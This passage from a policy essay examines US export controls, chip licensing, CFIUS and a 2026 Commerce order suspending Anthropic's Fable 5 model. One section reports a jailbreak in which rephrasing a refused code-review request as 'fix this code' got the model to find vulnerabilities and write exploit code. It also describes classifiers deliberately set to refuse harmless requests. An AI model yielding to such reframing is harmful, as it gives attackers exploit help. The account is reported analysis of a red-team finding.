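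COCOM closed in 1994, little more than two years after the Soviet Union broke up, but many of its controls outlasted it. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and still covers dual-use goods. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the Biden administration's short-lived 2025 plan to limit exports of AI chips and model weights back to this system. It also notes that COCOM restricted machines and blueprints, whereas the newest American controls can cut off a running service.

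The United States reviews foreign takeovers through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury. President Ford created it in 1975, mainly to monitor investment. Congress gave the president power to block deals in 1988, after public alarm over a Japanese company's plan to buy Fairchild Semiconductor. In 2018, Congress extended reviews to some minority investments in companies with sensitive technology or personal data. From 1988 to the end of 2024, presidents formally blocked or unwound fewer than ten deals. That number understates the committee's influence, because buyers usually withdraw once they learn the committee objects.

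In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. Courts cannot review the president's judgement that a deal endangers the country. But in 2014 a federal appeals court held that the government had denied Ralls due process by not letting it see and answer the unclassified evidence.

The 2018 bid by Broadcom, then based in Singapore, for the American chip designer Qualcomm is closer to the present disputes. Treasury officials argued that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and so let China dominate the next generation of mobile networks, and President Trump blocked the bid. The decision applied to one buyer, was motivated by rivalry with China, and rested on a finding that no court could overturn. Qualcomm's managers still chose its products, prices and customers. Takeover review can also give the government a say over a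 company's directors without putting the state in charge of management. When the French company Alcatel bought Lucent in 2006, it agreed to put the secret work of Lucent's Bell Labs under a separate American company whose directors needed the government's approval.

### Encryption and satellite navigation

For most of the twentieth century, armies and spies were the main users of strong encryption. The United States classed it as a munition, so software companies needed an export licence to sell it abroad. In the early 1990s officials readily approved only short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days using idle computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many to try. Because of the export rules, Netscape offered a version of its web browser with 128-bit keys in the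 United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad.

The Clinton administration also tried to secure access to private communications at home. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with keys that two government agencies would hold for investigators. Hardly anyone bought it. By then PGP, a free encryption program that Philip Zimmermann had released in 1991, had spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who argued that the export rules violated his right to publish his code, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export strong encryption to most buyers after a one-time review.

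Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the failure of the encryption controls to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. The danger that had justified the controls remained, since foreign armies and criminals could encrypt their messages better in 2000 than in 1990. Washington gave up a restriction that no longer prevented the harm and was costing American companies sales. The companies got the policy they wanted, as the company-influence reading would predict, but the rule they opposed had already stopped working.

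The Global Positioning System (GPS) belonged to the US military from the start. Anyone could receive its signal for free and companies competed to sell receivers, but the government deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which could cause position errors of about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and argue that this possibility alone was enough to make other powers want systems of their own. The Chinese developed BeiDou, the Europeans developed Galileo and the Russians restored their ageing GLONASS network. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars.

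The motives were somewhat more mixed than that. Europe also wanted a stronger space industry, and GLONASS had begun as a Soviet military project. Still, their alliance with the United States did not reassure European governments enough, and they committed to Galileo after the Americans had stopped degrading the GPS signal. That timing makes sense if they feared being denied the signal in the future more than they minded a present inconvenience.

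### Ordinary regulation of AI

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed example of ordinary rules for the models themselves. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

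In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Ordinary regulation can therefore include the power to take a model away from its users. It matters more whether the company knew the duty in advance and can contest the order.

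This looks like ordinary regulation by the standards of the previous section. But it covers a small class, and most of the companies that train the largest models are American or Chinese, so the burden falls mainly on foreign companies. The enforcement powers are also too new to have led to many fines or appeals.

American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois has added an audit law, SB 315. An audit lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but the developer still decides what to build and whom to serve. Both laws are mostly about seeing, the first level on the scale of seeing, permitting, directing and owning.

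### Does every strategic technology end under the state?

Most of the history supports Grogan's claim, which he limits to "national security applications". Outcomes for the rest of each industry varied much more.

| Technology | Security uses | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Government owns the weapons | State monopoly from 1946, licensed companies from 1954, private fuel from 1964 |
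| Communications satellites | Military runs its own systems and rents private capacity | One chosen company for international service, then open competition |
| Satellite navigation | Military runs the system | Free signal, private receivers, foreign rivals |
| Computers and machine tools | Military buys what it needs | Private markets, with licences for sales to adversaries |
| Encryption | Government approves the ciphers for its own secrets | Private, and largely free of export limits since 2000 |

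Any state with an army decides which equipment its soldiers use and which suppliers it trusts with secrets, whether it controls the whole industry, merely regulates it or takes its policy from the companies. Grogan's pattern therefore does little to show which of these three readings is correct.

The claim would be more informative if it meant that a government can always make a company supply its technology for security uses. Grogan comes close to saying this when he compares AI labs with electric utilities, which cannot cut off a defence contractor for making products they disapprove of. But utilities serve everyone under published duties, usually in exchange for a local monopoly and a regulated price. Officials could ask a legislature to write such duties for all AI labs, which would look like ordinary regulation. The comparison with utilities would not support them if they instead threatened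 one company over one contract.

Grogan's argument is also hard to refute. When Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply chain risk in March 2026, he wrote that a government victory would extend the state's authority over AI suppliers, while a defeat on procedural grounds would only postpone the confrontation. Because his argument fits either outcome, neither would be evidence for it.

Encryption is the hardest case for Grogan. He concedes that the government lost, but says it first established the principle that a state must have access to a strategic capability even when private parties hold it. Washington failed to get that access. The Clipper chip would have provided it, but buyers rejected it. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew the case after finding another way in. Grogan could answer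 that governments have never stopped asking. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers after the British government reportedly demanded access to the data. Governments have sought access for more than thirty years, but have obtained it only in some countries and for some products.

Grogan calls open-weight models a new form of government access, because an agency that holds the weights can run the model without asking its developer. This does free the agency from the developer's rules, but it frees everyone else too, so the state loses its say over who may have the model, as it did with encryption software. Models that run only on a company's own servers are more like GPS, because the government can cut off foreign users. The more believable that threat is, the more reason other countries have to pay for a substitute.

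## Are American chip export controls security rules or a way of running the market?

Washington has intervened in AI chips for longer than in any other layer of the industry. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence from BIS to send their most powerful processors to China. Much of what followed looks like routine security regulation, with technical limits in a published rule. But in 2025 the Trump administration also began to claim a share of the proceeds from sales it allowed, which looks more like bargaining.

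### How a chip control works

BIS starts with a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, used for many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 16,000. Since October 2023 the main threshold for data-centre chips has been a TPP of 4,800, and lower for chips that have high performance for their area.

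BIS then lists destinations and treats Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5) most strictly. The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The control depends on who owns the buyer as well as where it is, so an exporter also needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt. American law covers Nvidia's processors even though they are made in Taiwan, because they depend on American technology.

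An exporter who wants to send a chip above the threshold to a listed destination must apply for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, including the Pentagon, and decides under a review policy. If the policy is a presumption of denial, almost every application fails. If it is case-by-case review, officials weigh each application, and the outcome is harder to predict. The government can therefore open a market by changing only the review policy. Because case-by-case review leaves more to officials' judgment, a looser control can involve more discretion than a strict one.

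### From a limit to a price

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the October 2022 limits were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". The limits originally depended on both a chip's speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections, which put them just within the limits. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by no longer counting connection speed, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20. As in ordinary security regulation, officials set the limits and the company chose what to make within them.

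In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted every country into tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, limits on how much computing power most other countries could import, and a near-ban for embargoed countries. It also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear for the next eighteen months which parts of the old rule still applied. The withdrawal fits the view that companies influence the controls, but allied governments had objected too, so we can't tell from it whose objections mattered.

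Meanwhile the administration had turned to individual products. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. Officials relented after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. In August, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from AI chip sales in China, and its rival AMD accepted similar terms. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

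Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, thought the H20 might bring in as much as $5 billion in a quarter if geopolitical issues receded (Fortune, 2025), but by late October the company had sold only about $50 million worth under the licences, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). The government's 15 percent of those sales would have been $7.5 million.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20. BIS put this into a rule the following month. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, just above that of AMD's competing product, the MI325X. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

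- The exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules and screening its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The third condition addresses the risk that chips reach an army or a weapons laboratory. The first two also have a security rationale if the aim is to keep American developers ahead, but they give the government a say in how Nvidia divides scarce chips among its customers. The government collected its payment through a separate 25 percent tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China.

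Nvidia also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, but the administration did not agree, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026).

### The remote-access rule

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips could rent them. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in data centres across Southeast Asia. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access supplies a quarter of China's AI computing power. On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule, effective immediately, that is meant to stop such rentals.

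An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million units of TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. At about 16,000 units each, that is 750 H100s. It is only about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

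Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese video company. That comes to 11.2 million units, so the remote-access threshold does not apply. If the operator opens a second site, links it to the first so that the two share work, and rents another 100 chips there to a Chinese bank, the total rises to 12.8 million and both sites fall under the rule, because the threshold counts all such customers together and treats linked data centres as one. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export in a low-volume order without a licence, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

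The duty continues after the sale. An operator that bought its chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to Chinese customers needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original import. American-owned data centres are not exempt. Operators already over the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule does not define the "significant" computing power that triggers this deadline, though BIS appears to mean the same 12 million units. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

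Exporters have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre can't or won't supply enough information, WilmerHale's lawyers think BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. The National Law Review (2026) treats this more mildly, as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. BIS can also send is-informed letters to particular companies under the rule, and it will consider applications case by case.

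A second part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be passed on to forbidden users. BIS can add other countries. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on each product, quantity and recipient. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. A company like Microsoft might well have lobbied for that advantage, but officials who trust companies they can easily prosecute would probably grant it too.

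BIS invited comments for 60 days, until 19 January 2027. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Departments often argue over export rules, but an agency seldom announces that others wrote a rule it is publishing. WilmerHale's lawyers take this as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule at all. Before the rule appeared, however, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the Commerce Department itself was completing it.

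Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal over Huang's relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials link to Chinese intelligence. The scandal probably helps explain the timing, but the House of Representatives had already passed a bill with the same purpose in January. Who wrote the rule matters more for what happens next, because BIS officials must now decide applications under a text that their own agency disowns. Companies can't easily tell from the rule how those officials will decide.

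### Does the law cover rented chips?

BIS had previously told companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit anything to the user. It also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access through cloud services. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a version in the Senate, but it had not become law when BIS claimed that power in the rule. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

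The government's best answer is that the rule controls chips, not services. American export law already covers a chip after it leaves the country, and the regulations have long treated a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer that may need permission. The government can argue that renting chips to a Chinese company changes their use just as handing them to a Chinese army would. The weakness is that a cloud company uses its chips for the same purpose whoever rents them, and the customer never receives the chips.

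The *China syndrome* article makes the opposite complaint, that the rule leaves renting uncontrolled. A Chinese company needs no licence to rent, and if it stays under the threshold it could use several unconnected data centres. These would be good enough for answering customers' questions, but not for training one very large model, which needs thousands of chips working closely together. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access.

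A court might not settle the matter soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the law that governs how federal agencies make rules. BIS has no duty under that law to consult the public, and companies lack the usual right to sue over an arbitrary decision. They can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win. The comment period is also less reassuring than it looks, because BIS did not have to offer it and the rule took effect before anyone could comment.

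### Can the government charge for permission?

The same Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering an export licence application. The Constitution also forbids Congress to tax exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a harbour charge on exported cargo, because the charge was based on the value of the goods and not on the services that ships used. The 2025 arrangement looks unlawful on both grounds, because a payment of 15 percent of revenue is unrelated to the cost of processing an application. The administration's defenders could answer that the companies agreed to pay, and that a condition on a sale is different from an application fee. But Nvidia needed the licences, and the power to refuse them let the government obtain the money without passing a tax.

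The 2026 version is easier to defend in court. Presidents may put tariffs on imports on national security grounds, and the H200s come from Taiwan, so they are imports when they enter the United States for testing. But they enter only because the licence requires it, and the tariff exempted chips for American data centres, so it fell mainly on chips bound for elsewhere. A judge who looked at the purpose of the arrangement might call it an export tax. Nvidia and AMD are best placed to sue, but they also have the most to lose from winning, because ending the charge might also end the sales.

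Fees like these are much more likely if officials are making deals than if they are only regulating a danger, because a chip that endangers American soldiers does not become safer when the Treasury gets a quarter of the price. One security argument for a charge is that it makes Chinese buyers pay more for the same computing power, but an official who wanted that could limit the quantity instead. The sums are also too small to suggest that revenue was the main aim, at least in practice. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October 2026, so a 25 percent tariff would have raised at most $600 million, less than an hour of federal spending. The potential revenue was larger, though. Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, and a quarter of that would be $12.5 billion.

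### Approved, not shipped

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish those for AI chips bound for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The figures, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, are unusually good evidence because they also include requests that officials had rejected or not yet granted.

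The approvals let Nvidia sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and let AMD sell 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Alibaba had asked for about 950,000. The repeated figure looks like a cap on each supplier's sales to each customer, but the conditions listed by Financial Express include no such number. An equal limit is fairer than favouring one company, but if officials applied an unpublished quota, exporters could not have predicted the outcome from reading the rule.

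Critics noted that over 30 percent of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former official, called this "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The dates weaken this criticism, because only Tencent, with 150,000 chips, was on the list throughout. The Pentagon briefly added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February and did not restore them until June, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The list also mainly affects Pentagon contracts and does not forbid exports. Still, if chip controls are meant to keep computing power from China's army, it is hard to see why BIS granted Tencent's request in full.

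The records, dated 11 May 2026, list all of these approvals as "Approved, not shipped". A licence lets a company sell, but the buyer must still order the chips and meet the conditions, the chips must pass their tests, and in this case Chinese officials had to let them in. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The $2.4 billion of sales came after that.

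The number of chips that arrived is still unclear. Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. But Nvidia sold less than about $3.5 billion of licensed chips to China in the two quarters to October. If those sales included all the chips in Hong Kong, Nvidia charged less than $6,000 each for a processor that normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of the chips had not yet been recorded as sales, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

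In November Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason. No American official had publicly ordered the halt, although lawmakers from both parties were attacking the sales. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that Beijing had already largely refused delivery. Nvidia may therefore have given up less than the $2.4 billion suggests, and its decision is weak evidence of pressure from Washington.

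### Chips that needed no permission

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China through 2025. That would be roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so the estimated total is also equivalent to about three quarters of the H200s that BIS approved in the following six months. Because smuggling is hidden, any such estimate could be far off.

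American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that received at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia's products, over whether some of them reached China. In December Huang told two House committees that Nvidia complies with export law. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) cites Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying that Huang also acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China. Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say they were Nvidia's. Meeks is a political opponent describing a closed session, and the transcript should show whether his account is accurate.

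The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reported on a recent study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Blackwell chips. This is evidence that they had access to the chips, but not that anyone smuggled them, because the developers could have rented them abroad before November.

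The US government decides who may buy the chips openly, but because of smuggling it doesn't always decide who gets them. Smuggling also explains why officials keep widening the controls, from the chips themselves to sales to neighbouring countries and rented computing time. An ordinary regulator would also widen its rules if people kept evading them, so this expansion is weak evidence of state control.

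### Weighing the two halves

| Measure | Published rule? | Payment | Who could predict the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of 2022 and 2023 | Yes | None | Any exporter, since officials nearly always refused |
| H20 arrangement, 2025 | No | 15 percent of revenue | Only those in the negotiations |
| H200 policy, 2026 | Yes, with a separate tariff | 25 percent | Exporters could know the conditions but not the quantity |
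| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Yes, with comments afterwards | None | Exporters could know the threshold but not how officials will review applications |

Those who defend the controls as ordinary regulation can point to Nvidia's results. In the quarter when it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, its total revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. Washington did not set its prices, choose its products for other markets or stop it from becoming one of the most profitable companies in history. The government also refused the Blackwell sales that Nvidia wanted, which suggests that the company does not simply get its way. The bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, a large loss for a government to impose on its most valuable company. Kress replied that demand for newer chips is so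 strong that the rule will not affect revenue. If she is right, the rule would not show whether the government would prevail over Nvidia when the company stood to lose a lot of money.

The defence is weaker on the purpose of the controls. In 2022 the stated aim was to deny China chips for military use, a danger that officials could in principle define. By 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio was defending controls on chipmaking equipment as crucial to keeping America's technological edge, and Kessler was defending H200 sales because they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". These arguments lead to opposite policies, but both are about America's position in the market. Losing a lead over a competitor is not a defined danger, and any chip might shorten that lead, so a control meant to protect it could cover almost any sale and might never end. China's foreign ministry accused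 Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", but Beijing weakens its complaint by blocking the same chips for its own industrial reasons.

Most defenders of strict controls don't defend the payments. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Such a policy would leave no sales to tax and little for officials to negotiate. Huang accepts that sales need security limits but opposes a complete ban. He argues that shutting American companies out protects Chinese chipmakers from competition and forces them to improve, while selling to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China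 will help the US* (2026) reports this argument and Amodei's claim that sales would instead help China's own chip industry. Each man's company would gain from the policy he favours, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use them.

Even unlimited sales might not make China as dependent on American chips as Huang hopes. A country that fears losing access later has reason to build a substitute, as with GPS, and American officials could change their minds again. Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s suggests that Chinese officials also expect American chips to create dependence, and it means that Washington can't create that dependence by granting more licences.

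## Can Washington decide who may use an AI model?

Chip controls affect AI models only indirectly, by limiting computing power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied the export law behind those controls to two finished models, and their developer switched them off for every customer worldwide.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for cyber defence. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that seem to seek or give help with an attack. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests too, so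 that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report, told The Atlantic that Fable had refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". Willison (2026) quotes her view that this was the model "working as intended" for defenders. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

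At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, it needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so the order covered an engineer in Toronto, a German exchange student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own staff. The letter included a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

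Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users would do with them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks claimed that a trusted partner had demonstrated the bypass and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

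Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released that evening, did not mention any such request. In it, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), and that the vulnerabilities the jailbreak exposed were minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

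If those tests are right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have done the same work with a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong incentive to play down the problem. The bypass might also be able to do more than was demonstrated, and officials might reasonably have worried more about a small hole in Fable's safeguards than about a large one in a weaker model's. Anthropic responds that the technique did not give access to any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

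More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it has fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

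By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also refuses more harmless coding requests than the old one. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate.

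The government did not publish an assessment with the order. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who had evaluated the model, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had made that evaluation itself, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026).

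### What crosses the border when someone uses a model?

U.S. export law covers goods shipped abroad and also "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under the law, an engineer in Texas who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague has exported them to China.

If a Canadian in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a program for errors, the request travels to a data centre in the United States, the model runs there, and a few hundred words come back. The model's trained parameters, or weights, stay in the data centre. The Commerce Department must have been treating something in this exchange as an export, but lawyers disagree about what it could be.

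Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. A licence requirement for the weights would not affect the customer in Toronto, but it would affect Anthropic employees who handle the weights and are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some of those employees might be the researchers best able to repair the safeguards.

A model's answers might also be subject to control. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item, so working instructions for controlled hacking tools might need a licence, though the Canadian's corrected program would not. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary. His letter covered the models as a whole, regardless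 of what anyone asked them.

In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that letting someone use software on a remote computer is not an export if the code or technology isn't handed over. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS also said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown's lawyers both take the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

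The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of doing this.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the fullest answer to this argument by comparing models with ordinary software. Deemed-export rules cover source code, which people can read, but exclude object code, which computers run, even though experts can partly reconstruct source code from object code. The chance that someone might distil a model therefore seems a poor reason to treat every use of it as a release. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, which would justify a limit on the number of questions better than a ban on asking any.

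Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Canada and Britain are not among those countries, and Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person. The government's best defence is that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a customer in Toronto, so a ban limited to the listed countries would miss such customers. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds this kind of caution persuasive. On her reading, officials stop the possible export first and argue about the technical merits afterwards.

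The four members of Congress read the Act as requiring an interagency and public-notice process before officials identify an emerging technology, and they asked whether Commerce had followed it. Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not need one. If the members read the Act correctly, his answer covers the power to send those letters but not the power over emerging technologies.

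Some of the disagreement among lawyers comes from timing. Rozenshtein, who found the legal framework "facially plausible", published his analysis on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg printed the letter. Lawyers who wrote later could check the letter's citations, and they were more sceptical.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful while it was in force. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and a customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the government can argue that a judge has nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce has kept the option of doing it again. An order this short can easily end before a court rules on it.

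### The voluntary route

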